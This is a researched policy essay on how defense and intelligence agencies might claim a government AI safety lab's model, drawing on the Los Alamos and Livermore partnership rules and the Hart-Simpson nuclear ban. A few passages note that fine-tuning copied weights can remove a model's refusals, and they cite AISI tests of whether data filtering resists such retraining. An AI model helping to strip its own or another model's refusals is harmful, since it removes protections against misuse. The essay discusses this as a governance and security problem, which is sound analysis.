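# Pressure to turn a government AI safety lab's model to defense and intelligence work

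## What a government safety lab's model is and how an agency could claim it

A government safety lab is a publicly funded body whose stated purpose is to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Existing labs, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, mostly test models built by private companies. Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed a public project that would train its own model, at least as capable as the best commercial ones, partly to learn how such systems go wrong and how to control them.

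The same model could find holes in an adversary's software, sift intercepted messages or help plan an operation. The defense and intelligence agencies of the government that paid for it would have reasons to want it, and the lab would need a law or rule to refuse them. Governments have faced versions of this problem in nuclear weapons research, civilian nuclear power, encryption, spaceflight and particle physics, and since 2025 in AI itself. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's confrontation with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 drew public attention to the related question of when a government decides that an AI lab matters too much to stay in private hands.

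### Models and weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Numbers called weights determine what the function computes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a model from the company Meta, has 405 billion of them. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the model a passage, measures the error in its prediction of what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Further training, in which people or other programs grade the model's answers, produces a model that follows instructions and writes working code.

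A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2's. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million counting only the hardware's wear during the run, and closer to $1 billion counting the hardware's full price. Belfield expected the cost to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held.

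A trained model is stored as a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. With a comparatively small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, they can also change what it does, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Copies of the file can't be recalled. Safety testers face this risk too, because some tests require the full weights, and a tester who hosts them becomes a target for thieves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for a larger US testing body, therefore asks for a facility with no outside network connection, built to withstand attacks by hostile states.

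### Why a public lab would train its own

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) comes closest to the idea of a safety lab with its own frontier model. Hammond argues that companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is inefficient but easy to study, and that deliberately training an AI to be bad, to see how it misbehaves, is too risky for a private firm. Few outside researchers have unrestricted access to a large model. A government could also fund models well ahead of what the market supports, and so learn what such systems can do years before anyone sells them.

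Some people who want a public lab think it does not need a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that much published work on evaluation uses models that others have already trained. The laboratory it describes would do the same, and would build only smaller models from scratch, since an industry-scale one can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The disagreement is about whether the failures worth studying appear in small models. Hammond thinks testing larger models will improve understanding the most. If Hammond is right, the lab would have safety reasons to build the kind of model an army would want.

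The public record shows no government safety institute that has trained a frontier model, but that record is good only for Britain and does not settle what institutes in Japan, Korea or China have done. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its published log of work up to October 26, 2026 lists tests of other developers' models, testing tools, grants and joint statements, but no frontier model of its own. AISI staff have helped train much smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), a collaboration between AISI and the research group EleutherAI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, about a sixtieth the size of the largest Llama 3.1.

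The equivalent body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. Its mid-2025 budget of $10 million a year would barely cover the low end of Belfield's range for a single training run. Even if CAISI were enlarged as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, its secure cluster might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1.

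Public money does reach larger models by other routes. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs, which Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, cite as precedents for public ownership rather than for safety research. In Britain, the company Cosine plans to train a frontier model on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists the defense contractor BAE among the project's initial partners.

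### What the proposals leave unsaid about military use

Hammond's project would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to share plans and safety rules in confidence. It would build government data centers cut off from outside networks, and compel the companies to do safety research jointly and train their riskiest models in those centers. It would also open large models to academic researchers and offer a platform for training models for "within-government needs". The Energy Department would oversee the project, or else a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

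Hammond does not mention the armed forces or the intelligence services, but two features of the plan would let them use the model anyway. The Pentagon is part of the government, so its needs are "within-government needs" on any ordinary reading. The Energy Department, Hammond's first choice of host, also runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories through its National Nuclear Security Administration, so a weapons program could ask for the model within its own department.

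Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a more detailed design, including a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states led by the United States would own the project and hire companies to do the development. The project would aim to benefit humanity "while preventing destructive or destabilising applications". The founders would encrypt the weights and divide the pieces among themselves, and unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Every founder would also hold a kill switch for the data centers. These safeguards are mainly meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project.

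They do less against an ordinary request. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry any routine decision alone and to block any major one. Deploying a model and releasing its weights count as major decisions, but the draft does not settle whether running paid jobs for one member's air force would count as deployment or as routine. The closest it comes to limiting military use is a promise to outside countries "in good standing" that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty. That would forbid invading such a country, but not missile defense or operations against a country that has lost its good standing.

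Belfield is franker about the problem. Belfield thinks CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a poor model for the "CERN for AI" that many people call for, because CERN's work has no significant military application and frontier AI's does. Belfield considers the program in which the United States and its allies share the cost of the F-35 fighter a closer model. Belfield ranks three kinds of project (private, national, allied) on seven properties, and the purely national one ranks best on security but worst on being peaceful, non-adversarial and hard to misuse. "Peaceful" here means unlikely to provoke a conflict, so a project could rank well on it even if its owners' armed forces used its work.

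Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national labs overseen by Congress if stock market investors give up on them, and they do not discuss military use. Other proposals start from defense. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues for publicly owned AI because it would strengthen national security, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) opens with the strategic advantage that superhuman AI would give whoever controls it. Security agencies would be the intended customers of such projects, so they would hardly need to claim the model. The civilian proposals mostly do not address whether an agency could claim theirs.

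### Five degrees of claim

An agency can want anything from an afternoon of the lab's time to the lab itself. From lightest to heaviest:

1. The lab answers an agency's questions. An intelligence service might ask whether a new foreign model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The lab's staff do the work and the model stays where it is. Some plans build this in: under the Federation of American Scientists' scheme for a bigger CAISI, the director would advise the president on AI risks and could put warnings into the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary.

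2. The lab runs tasks for the agency for payment, such as searching a piece of software for flaws. It can see each task and turn one down. The danger is gradual, since a lab that hires staff and buys chips on the strength of one customer's money will find that customer hard to refuse.

3. The lab hands over a copy of the weights. The agency runs the model on its own classified machines, and the lab no longer knows what the model is doing. Builders can try to limit the damage in advance. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology before training, and AISI reports that filtering of this kind can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defenses that developers add afterward. But in October 2026 AISI found that in models of proteins the protection does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An agency with its own classified data and plenty of computing power is a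 harder case than the attackers in such tests.

4. The lab retrains the model for military use. Its researchers fine-tune the model on the agency's data, or remove refusals that get in the agency's way.

5. A defense or intelligence body takes over the lab. Every lighter claim then becomes an internal instruction, and safety research continues for as long as the new parent wants it.

The scale measures how much of the lab the agency takes, which is not quite the same as how much harm follows. Retraining ranks above copying the weights because the agency takes the researchers as well as their model. But a copy of the weights may do more damage than a retrained model that stays on lab machines under the lab's supervision.

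### Kinds of barrier

A rule meant to keep a civilian activity separate from a military one is often called a firewall. Six kinds matter here, and they differ most in who can remove them.

| Barrier | How it works | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban | A law forbids a particular transfer or use | The legislature, or an official to whom the law gives a waiver |
| Treaty | The state owes the restriction to other states | The parties together, or one state by withdrawing |
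| Separate institution | A civilian body holds the lab's budget and gives its orders | Whoever has the power to reorganize the government |
| Mission clause in a charter | The founding document defines the lab's purpose | The sponsor, by amendment or by generous reading |
| Approval procedure | A named board or official must agree to each request | That board or official, or whoever appoints them |
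| Contract terms | The supplier lists permitted and forbidden uses | The parties, at signing or renewal |

A lab's mission clause can commit it to civilian or defense work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes setting up a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for and an outside organization runs. One existing center, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has the mission of developing new capabilities for the Defense Department. The federation also lists "mission creep" among past complaints about such centers, so someone would need to enforce a civilian mission clause.

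What an approval board can prevent depends on which decisions it reviews. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a US government project, especially over training new models and expanding what a system may do. Such a board could stop a dangerous training run, but unless its authority also covered who may use a finished model, it might have no say when the Pentagon asked for a copy.

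Contract terms seem weakest when the lab belongs to the government. A private company can, in principle, sue over a breach or walk away, although Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept national defense contracts, and that lawyers dispute how far this power reaches. Two agencies under one president rarely sue each other. Their disputes go to the White House, where the defense secretary usually outranks the director of a research lab, even though the director has more expertise.

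### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to each case. The first is how much the agency wanted the asset, given its alternatives. The Pentagon can buy AI from several companies, so it would have little reason to want a public model that trails theirs. Agencies would have strong reason to want the models from Hammond's lab, which would be beyond what private firms can afford. The second question is what barrier stood in the way, and whether its wording covered the claim the agency actually made. The third is who could waive the barrier, and whether that person answered to the agency, a rival department, Congress or a foreign government. The fourth is whether the agency made a claim, how large the claim was, and whether the barrier held. The first and fourth need to be read together, because a barrier that no agency ever pushed against will look as sound as one that held under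 pressure.

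## Los Alamos and Livermore: laboratories that work for many agencies

The Energy Department, which Hammond would put in charge of a safety project, already owns laboratories that other agencies hire. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the country's nuclear weapons. Their scientists also study fusion energy, cancer drugs and the power grid, and they do paid work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A laboratory that does weapons or intelligence work alongside civilian science is called a dual-mission laboratory.

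The history of Los Alamos and Livermore shows how an outside agency gets a government laboratory to work for it in ordinary times, and what officials check before they approve the work. It can't show whether a firewall against military work would hold, because no law ever barred either laboratory from such work.

### Civilian control of a military program

During the Second World War the Army ran the project to build an atomic bomb, and the University of California administered Los Alamos for it. The university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, founded by the physicist Ernest Lawrence, designed equipment for separating uranium and sent staff to help with the first test. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The President appointed its five members, and it took over in 1947.

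The law settled who owned the laboratories and who gave them orders, but it did not limit what they could work on. The commission could make bombs as long as the President consented at least once a year, and the President could order it to hand them to the armed forces. The services had a liaison committee at the commission and could appeal decisions they disliked to the President. Civilian control therefore meant that a civilian agency built the weapons. A safety lab under a civilian department would get the same protection, a civilian chain of command with no restriction on customers.

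### How the weapons laboratories came to do civilian science

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American experts had expected. Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, and in 1952 the commission opened one at Livermore as a branch of the Berkeley laboratory.

*Nuclear Testing and Fallout Programs at the University of California*, a history of the two sites, describes how most of Livermore's early civilian work grew out of its weapons work. Physicists who understood hydrogen bombs were the obvious people to attempt controlled fusion power. Los Alamos also took part in that program, which was secret until 1958. Fallout from tests raised the question of what radiation does to the body, so Livermore set up a biomedical program in 1963, and by the end of the decade it was studying DNA.

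One offshoot was Plowshare, a program to dig harbors and canals with nuclear explosions. In July 1962 its engineers detonated a 100-kiloton device 635 feet under the Nevada desert to study the crater it would make. Plowshare had its own division at Livermore, but the weapons divisions designed its explosives, so the civilian program depended on the military one. Plowshare ended in 1972 after public and political opposition.

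In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, produced the first laboratory fusion reaction to give off more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Newspapers covered the result as a step toward clean power, but the weapons budget still pays for the facility because the laser also tests the computer codes that Livermore uses to check warheads without exploding them.

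### Z Division and the CIA

Other agencies came to Livermore because its staff had knowledge they lacked. American intelligence wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, and bomb designers were best able to tell from the debris. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002), in its fiftieth-anniversary history, traces the formal relationship to a 1965 memorandum of understanding between the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Livermore then set up a Special Projects Group, known as Z Division, to assess foreign nuclear programs.

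Z Division's first leader, Dale Nielsen, described two jobs. The first was to work out what nuclear devices Russia and later China were testing, using methods the laboratory had developed for sampling the air after American tests. The second was to build intelligence equipment "as requested". This second job had no obvious boundary, and it included building a detector for hidden microphones. In a trial at a Virginia safe house, the Livermore team found the four microphones the CIA had planted and one more.

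The microphone detector had little to do with nuclear weapons. By 2002 the division's successor covered chemical and biological weapons, terrorist groups and attacks on computer networks. Nobody had to break a rule to expand the work this way, because the laboratory's owner had agreed to the relationship at the start and each new request was a reasonable extension of the one before.

Livermore also worked for the armed services. Its D Division had the job of anticipating their needs, and in the late 1970s it wrote Janus, a battle simulation in which two players watched separate screens and gave orders in real time. Planners used Livermore simulations for the 1991 Gulf War and for Somalia and Bosnia.

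By the four questions, demand was strong and there was almost no barrier to meeting it. The CIA could not get bomb designers' judgment elsewhere, and the agency with the power to refuse worked on weapons itself.

### The split from Berkeley

Putting weapons design at Livermore let the older Berkeley laboratory concentrate on basic research and do less classified work. The two became separate national laboratories in 1971.

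Berkeley describes its research today as unclassified. That is good evidence of its policy but weaker evidence about every contract since 1971, because a public description might omit a secret project. It is safe to conclude that weapons design left Berkeley and didn't come back. But defense agencies can hire Berkeley through the same departmental procedure they use for Livermore.

The split between Berkeley and Livermore is the most encouraging precedent here for anyone who wants a civilian lab. But Berkeley could give up weapons work because Livermore was there to do it, so the government lost nothing by separating them. If a safety lab had the only public frontier model, keeping the lab civilian would leave the military without one, unless the Pentagon had its own or could buy one as good.

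### What share of the money is for weapons

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group based near Livermore that campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, says nuclear weapons activities make up roughly 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal 2027. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) confirms this, listing $2,837 million for weapons activities out of Livermore's $3,204 million, or 88.6%. The share at Los Alamos is almost the same, at 89.3%.

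Those tables count only Energy Department money, which makes the laboratories' work look less varied than it is. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) covers funding from every source and puts the weapons program's share at about 64% for fiscal 2025. The next largest customer is the Defense Department, with $380 million, over three times what Livermore got from the Energy Department's Office of Science. For Los Alamos, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026) estimates work for outside agencies at $225 million a year, based on past years.

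| Laboratory and year | What the total includes | Weapons money | Total | Weapons share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 2027 request | Energy Department only | $2,837m | $3,204m | 89% |
| Los Alamos, 2027 request | Energy Department only | $6,033m | $6,754m | 89% |
| Los Alamos, 2027 request | With estimated outside work | about $6bn | about $7bn | 86% |
| Livermore, 2025 | Energy Department only | $2,405m | $2,815m | 85% |
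| Livermore, 2025 | All sources | $2,384m | $3,706m | 64% |

The weapons figures in the two Livermore rows for 2025 are not directly comparable, because the department counts security as part of weapons activities while the laboratory lists it separately, at $175 million. Counting all of that as weapons money would raise the 64% to about 69%.

Livermore's weapons budget also covers fusion research, including the ignition laser. That research accounts for $579 million, about a fifth, of the lab's weapons money in the 2027 request. Counting it as science would make the weapons share much lower, but Congress funds it as weapons work, and a laboratory that lost its weapons mission would probably lose the laser too.

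### Strategic Partnership Projects

Energy Department laboratories do work for other agencies under the name Strategic Partnership Projects, formerly Work for Others. NNSA, the weapons agency, advertises the service on its page *Strategic Partnership Projects*, which lists artificial intelligence, reverse engineering, and "collection and linguistics services" among the things customers can order. Customers pay the full cost.

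The Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order the department approved on August 5, sets the rules for federal customers. It gives three purposes for the work: to help agencies reach goals they couldn't reach alone, to give them access to unusual facilities when private ones are inadequate, and to maintain the laboratories' core skills.

The order covers work for customers outside the Energy Department, so it does not apply when NNSA's own weapons program wants something from a department laboratory. The nearest military customer for a safety lab in the department would therefore be exempt from this process. Work that the Department of Homeland Security funds directly is also exempt, because it falls under a separate order.

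### An intelligence agency asks for the model

Suppose Livermore had trained a frontier model for safety research with Energy Department money. An intelligence agency wants to pay the laboratory's staff to run the model on the software in a foreign country's telephone equipment and report any flaws that would let the agency break in. This is the second degree of claim, a paid task, and the weights stay at Livermore.

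The agency must first confirm in writing that the arrangement complies with the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency buy services from another when the head of the buying agency decides that this is in the government's best interest. If that law does not apply, the agency can cite another authority, such as Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs American intelligence. The agency must also confirm that it has followed federal rules on competitive purchasing and that, to the best of its knowledge, the work will not put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies. The order supplies two sentences of sample wording for the statement.

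Next, a contracting officer must ensure that four determinations are made and certify them in writing. The private company that runs Livermore can't do this itself. The contracting officer is the federal official who administers the company's contract.

1. The work is consistent with, or complementary to, the missions of the department and the laboratory. Livermore calls itself a national security laboratory that serves NNSA "and other federal agencies", and Executive Order 12333 itself gives the Energy Department the job of supporting the intelligence agencies with technical expertise. This one passes easily.

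2. The work will not harm the department's own programs at the site. The safety researchers might object that the job would take chips and staff away from them. The agency could answer by paying for more of both.

3. The work will not put the laboratory in direct competition with the domestic private sector. This is the only determination that might give trouble.

4. The work will not create a damaging future burden on the department's resources. A single study of telephone software would not. A permanent service, with staff hired for one customer, might.

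Because an intelligence agency is paying from an intelligence budget, the request also needs approval from the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. The office's director reviews the project in coordination with the NNSA field office at Livermore and, unless the customer wants duplication, checks whether it duplicates existing work. The director can reject the request. But the office handles the department's dealings with the intelligence agencies, and the order directs it to follow intelligence law and procedure and does not instruct it to protect a civilian research program.

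The first request therefore takes several signatures, but the second may take fewer. A field office can approve a "master scope of work", a general description of a class of jobs for federal customers. After that, the company running the laboratory decides whether a new job fits the description. If it does, the company tells the contracting officer in writing, and the original certification covers the job without a federal official having to approve it individually. The contracting officer can review the decision and still has to add the money to the contract.

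A master scope can cover classified jobs only if the responsible federal security official specifically approves. The intelligence office's approval is a separate requirement, which the procedure for master scopes does not remove. The shortcut is therefore narrower for the telephone job than for an ordinary unclassified study. Still, once the security official had agreed, the laboratory's managers would decide whether the tenth piece of foreign software was the same kind of work as the first.

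Other provisions also favor speed. Field offices must notify headquarters of sensitive projects, but the notice may not delay the work. Their reviews may not be "more burdensome or restrictive" than the order itself, so a field manager would have trouble adding an extra safety review for AI projects. Officials can ask for an exemption from the whole order, including in a national emergency.

The four determinations cover mission fit, burden and competition, but not what the customer will do with the result. The order requires separate approval for some subjects, including experiments on people and animals, and the department could add AI to that list by amending the order. As written, the order does not require the officer certifying the telephone job to consider whether a safety lab should find flaws in order to exploit them.

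A request for a copy of the weights fits the order less well. The order defines a partnership project as work by the department's staff or contractors, or use of its facilities, and copying a file hardly counts as either. An agency's lawyers might present the copying as the last step of a paid project. They might instead look for another authority, in which case even these four checks could no longer apply.

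### Would the competition test stop it?

The test now appears much harder to meet for AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May 2026 eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to put their frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. An agency that can get a commercial model on a secret network will struggle to explain why it needs a government laboratory to run a similar one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, one of the laws behind partnership projects, also permits research for outsiders only where private facilities are inadequate.

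In practice the officer has wide discretion. NNSA already advertises AI as a service to other agencies, so the department evidently does not think the existence of AI companies rules out all AI work. Customers usually ask for a model plus cleared staff who understand the subject and work on data that companies may not see, and no firm sells exactly that. The order forbids the laboratory to bid against companies for a federal contract, but an agency can avoid this problem by going directly to the laboratory without a competition.

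The bigger problem is that the test would be most likely to block work on a public model that merely matched the commercial ones, which is the model agencies need least. If the laboratory's model were well ahead of the market, as Hammond wants, no company would offer an equivalent and the work would pass. It would also pass if the model did something that commercial models refuse to do. The test protects companies from a subsidized rival, but it would not protect a safety lab when the lab most needed it.

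Firms that earn money from classified AI might still complain that a public laboratory was taking their business, and they have allies in Congress. Their opposition could be a stronger obstacle than any objection from a safety researcher, but it would disappear if the firms were running the laboratory or supplying the model.

### Commercial models on the weapons computers

So far the weapons laboratories have instead brought in models that companies trained. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, would share it.

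Venado opened in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia processors that each combine a CPU and a GPU. In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, DNA, disease treatment and keeping the power grid running. By August 2025, it was on the classified network and running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Its new uses included the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. According to the laboratory's announcement, "the plan was always to move the machine" to a secure network.

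There is no reason to doubt that, so Venado is not a case of the military seizing a civilian computer. Still, a year of civilian use gave the disease researchers no claim on the machine that could outlast the plan. Los Alamos promised another AI computer for basic science in 2026, which softens the loss, but that also depends on the laboratory's continued goodwill.

Livermore opened Claude, Anthropic's model, to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* listed nuclear deterrence among the research Claude would support, along with energy and materials science. The laboratories also saw a weakness in depending on companies. In March 2026, after the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department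 was reviewing every contract and use.

The laboratories also want their own models because they hold secret data, such as warhead records, that a company can't train on. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype by federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and the sites combine what the model has learned without pooling the data. Si Hammond, an official involved in the project, told Sandia Lab News that NNSA will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified material.

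Los Alamos National Laboratory has new AI hardware on order. The laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes Mission as a computer for weapons work, with one section for training models of more than 500 billion weights, larger than the biggest Llama 3.1, and another for running frontier models. Los Alamos expects to start classified production work on it in March 2028. NNSA says a second new machine, Vision, will support AI for energy and science as well as national security.

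These plans could make NNSA either less or more interested in a safety lab. If NNSA can train a good model on its own secrets, it has less need of anyone else's model, and a separate safety lab might be left alone, much as Berkeley was. But a machine that can handle 500 billion weights does not guarantee a frontier model. Training one also takes skilled people, and a safety lab in the same department would have them. In that case NNSA would want the lab's staff more than its model file, which is the fourth degree of claim.

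Sharing a site also creates a security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that a foreign hacker after a company's AI secrets could end up in systems close to nuclear work. The government might mistake ordinary commercial theft for spying on the arsenal and respond much more harshly. A safety lab at Los Alamos would be well guarded, but it would also take on this risk.

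### Does outside work preserve a laboratory or redirect it?

Defenders of partnership projects say they maintain the skills a weapons laboratory needs in a crisis, since crises are too rare to keep its staff in practice. The Department of Defense and Department of Energy's 2010 *Memorandum of Agreement* calls Pentagon money "vital" to the Energy Department's own defense research and the science that supports it. In the 1990s, for example, Livermore's scientists and defense officials put money into detecting biological weapons, when few people worried about them. When the anthrax letters came in 2001, Livermore had a handheld detector that could identify a germ in under half an hour.

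The same argument would apply to a safety lab. Its researchers would see attacks and failures in intelligence work that they would never find in published research, and an agency's money could pay for chips that Congress wouldn't fund. Refusing all such work might leave the lab with less money and less knowledge of the dangers it was set up to study.

The opposite argument is that a laboratory's priorities shift toward those of whoever funds it. Tri-Valley CAREs goes further. Writing about Livermore's part in the Genesis Mission, the government's program of AI for science, it argues that even projects described as basic science can strengthen the staff, models and computers that serve nuclear weapons. This is plainly true of shared equipment, and Plowshare worked that way sixty years ago. But the argument proves less than the group wants, because the same reasoning would make every physics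 department that trains a future bomb designer part of the weapons program.

The budget offers better evidence of drift, and most of it points to the laboratory's owner as the cause. Tri-Valley CAREs' *90% of Livermore Lab Budget Now for Nuclear Weapons Activities* reports that the fiscal 2026 request cut Livermore's renewable energy work to zero. Congress kept about $5 million in the budget line that now holds that work, down from $20 million the year before, and the 2027 request is for zero again. Over the same two years, Office of Science funding for Livermore would fall from $56 million to $38 million, while weapons funding would grow by $432 million. These changes came from the administration that owns the laboratory, not from an outside customer, and the civilian programs were small enough to cut without much opposition.

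Outside customers have less influence over these laboratories because the laboratories are so big. Partnership projects made up 13% of Livermore's operating costs in fiscal 2025, and Livermore would survive without them. But that 13% was $449 million, about 45 times CAISI's mid-2025 budget. An agency contract that would be a tiny share of Livermore's budget could become most of a small safety lab's income within a year.

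The order's one safeguard against a lab depending on a single customer is a yearly ceiling on partnership work at each site. A low ceiling would prevent that dependence, but the officials who set it belong to the department that benefits from the work. The overhead on each project can also include money for research that the laboratory chooses itself, so the scientists with the most freedom to follow their own ideas may owe some of that freedom to the customers they would have to turn away.

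## Tritium from civilian reactors: a legal ban and what it left out

Los Alamos and Livermore had no legal barrier to defense work, but American nuclear power stations do. Since 1983, federal law has banned the use of their plutonium in bombs. Twenty years after the ban passed, one of those stations began making tritium, another bomb ingredient, which the ban does not cover.

### What the ban covers

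Power reactors burn uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, the easily split isotope, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. As the fuel burns, some of the other uranium turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium from the used fuel, and it could then be put in warheads. By 1982 American power reactors were discharging about 1,500 metric tons of used fuel a year.

Senators Gary Hart and Alan Simpson proposed to close this route. The Senate's environment committee backed them, arguing that using commercial fuel for bombs would damage American credibility when the United States asked other countries to keep their nuclear programs peaceful. The committee said it would also burden the power industry by tending to erase the distinction between its work and the military's.

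The Energy Department objected to the ban. At a March 1982 hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Nuclear Waste Policy Act* (1982), Deputy Secretary Kenneth Davis testified that the department had no plans to use civilian plutonium. He added that an emergency might require it, that other nuclear powers had kept the option, and that the department would seek Congress's views first. Hart replied that the ban would hold the department to that promise, and that Congress would repeal it quickly if the need was real. Davis preferred not to depend on a repeal. The two men mainly disagreed about whether the department should need Congress's approval, rather than just its views, when the need arose.

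The Senate adopted Hart's ban by 88 votes to 9 on March 30, as an amendment to a bill funding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 561*). The House voted 281 to 107 against a motion to remove it (League of Conservation Voters, *Military Use of Civilian Nuclear Reactors*, 1982). The ban became law in January 1983.

The Hart-Simpson amendment is a single sentence, subsection (e) of the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material*. Its scope depends on four phrases:

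- The ban covers "special nuclear material". The Atomic Energy Act defines this as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the regulator adds to the list.
- The material must come from a facility with a civilian license, either commercial or for medicine and research.
- The ban binds every federal agency and "any other person". They may not transfer, reprocess or use the material, or make it available in any other way.
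- The forbidden purpose is "nuclear explosive purposes". Other military uses, such as fuel for submarine reactors, fall outside it.

The ban gives no official the power to waive it. But because it depends on the reactor being licensed, it would probably not cover plutonium from a reactor that the Energy Department bought and ran itself. Davis confirmed at the hearing that the department was studying whether to buy a commercial reactor in Washington State.

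For plutonium, the government appears to have kept to the ban. The law's text has not changed since 1983, and there is no public evidence of a breach. The ban has not been tested much, though, because the government has had more plutonium than it wants. In 1995 President Clinton declared 200 tons of plutonium and enriched uranium surplus to defense needs. In September 2026 the government was planning to give 19.7 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium to private companies, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). The groups opposing that plan rely on environmental law, since Hart-Simpson restricts only the movement of plutonium from civilian reactors to bombs.

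### Why the government needed a reactor

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. A few grams of it increase the force of a nuclear explosion, and every American warhead is designed to use it. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so the government has to keep replacing it. The Energy Department made tritium in its own reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, until 1988, when the last one shut down over safety problems. For the next decade it recycled tritium from dismantled warheads. The department expected to need a new source by 2005 that could produce up to 3 kilograms a year.

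In 1995 the department began developing two options for making tritium. It could pay a commercial power station to make it alongside electricity, or build a particle accelerator. In 1997 it added a third option, the Fast Flux Test Facility, a test reactor it already owned in Washington State.

The commercial option requires little change to the power station, which generates electricity throughout. The operator loads steel rods filled with a lithium ceramic in place of rods that would otherwise absorb surplus neutrons. A neutron that strikes a lithium-6 nucleus splits it into helium and tritium (⁶Li + n → ³H + ⁴He), and a metal layer inside the rod captures the tritium. After about 18 months the operator removes the rods and ships them to Savannah River, where workers heat them to release the tritium.

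The department estimated that this could cost as little as $613 million over seven years. An accelerator would cost $3.4 to $4.4 billion over a similar period.

### The reasoning of the 1998 review

Congress asked for a senior review of the commercial option before the Department of Energy made its choice. Officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department, the arms control agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took part. The review produced the department's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998).

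The reviewers first asked whether the plan was legal. The Hart-Simpson ban covered special nuclear material, and tritium did not qualify because it can't sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Act classed it as byproduct material, which includes most things that become radioactive inside a reactor. The Nonproliferation Treaty also permitted the plan, since it allows the United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, to make weapons and the materials for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, does not track tritium and reported no legal impediment.

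The regulator could in theory have closed the gap by adding tritium to the list. Under the U.S. Code, it would have had to find that tritium can release substantial atomic energy and that listing it served "the common defense and security", and the President would have had to agree in writing. A government that wanted tritium for its warheads was unlikely to list it. *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirms that the regulator never did.

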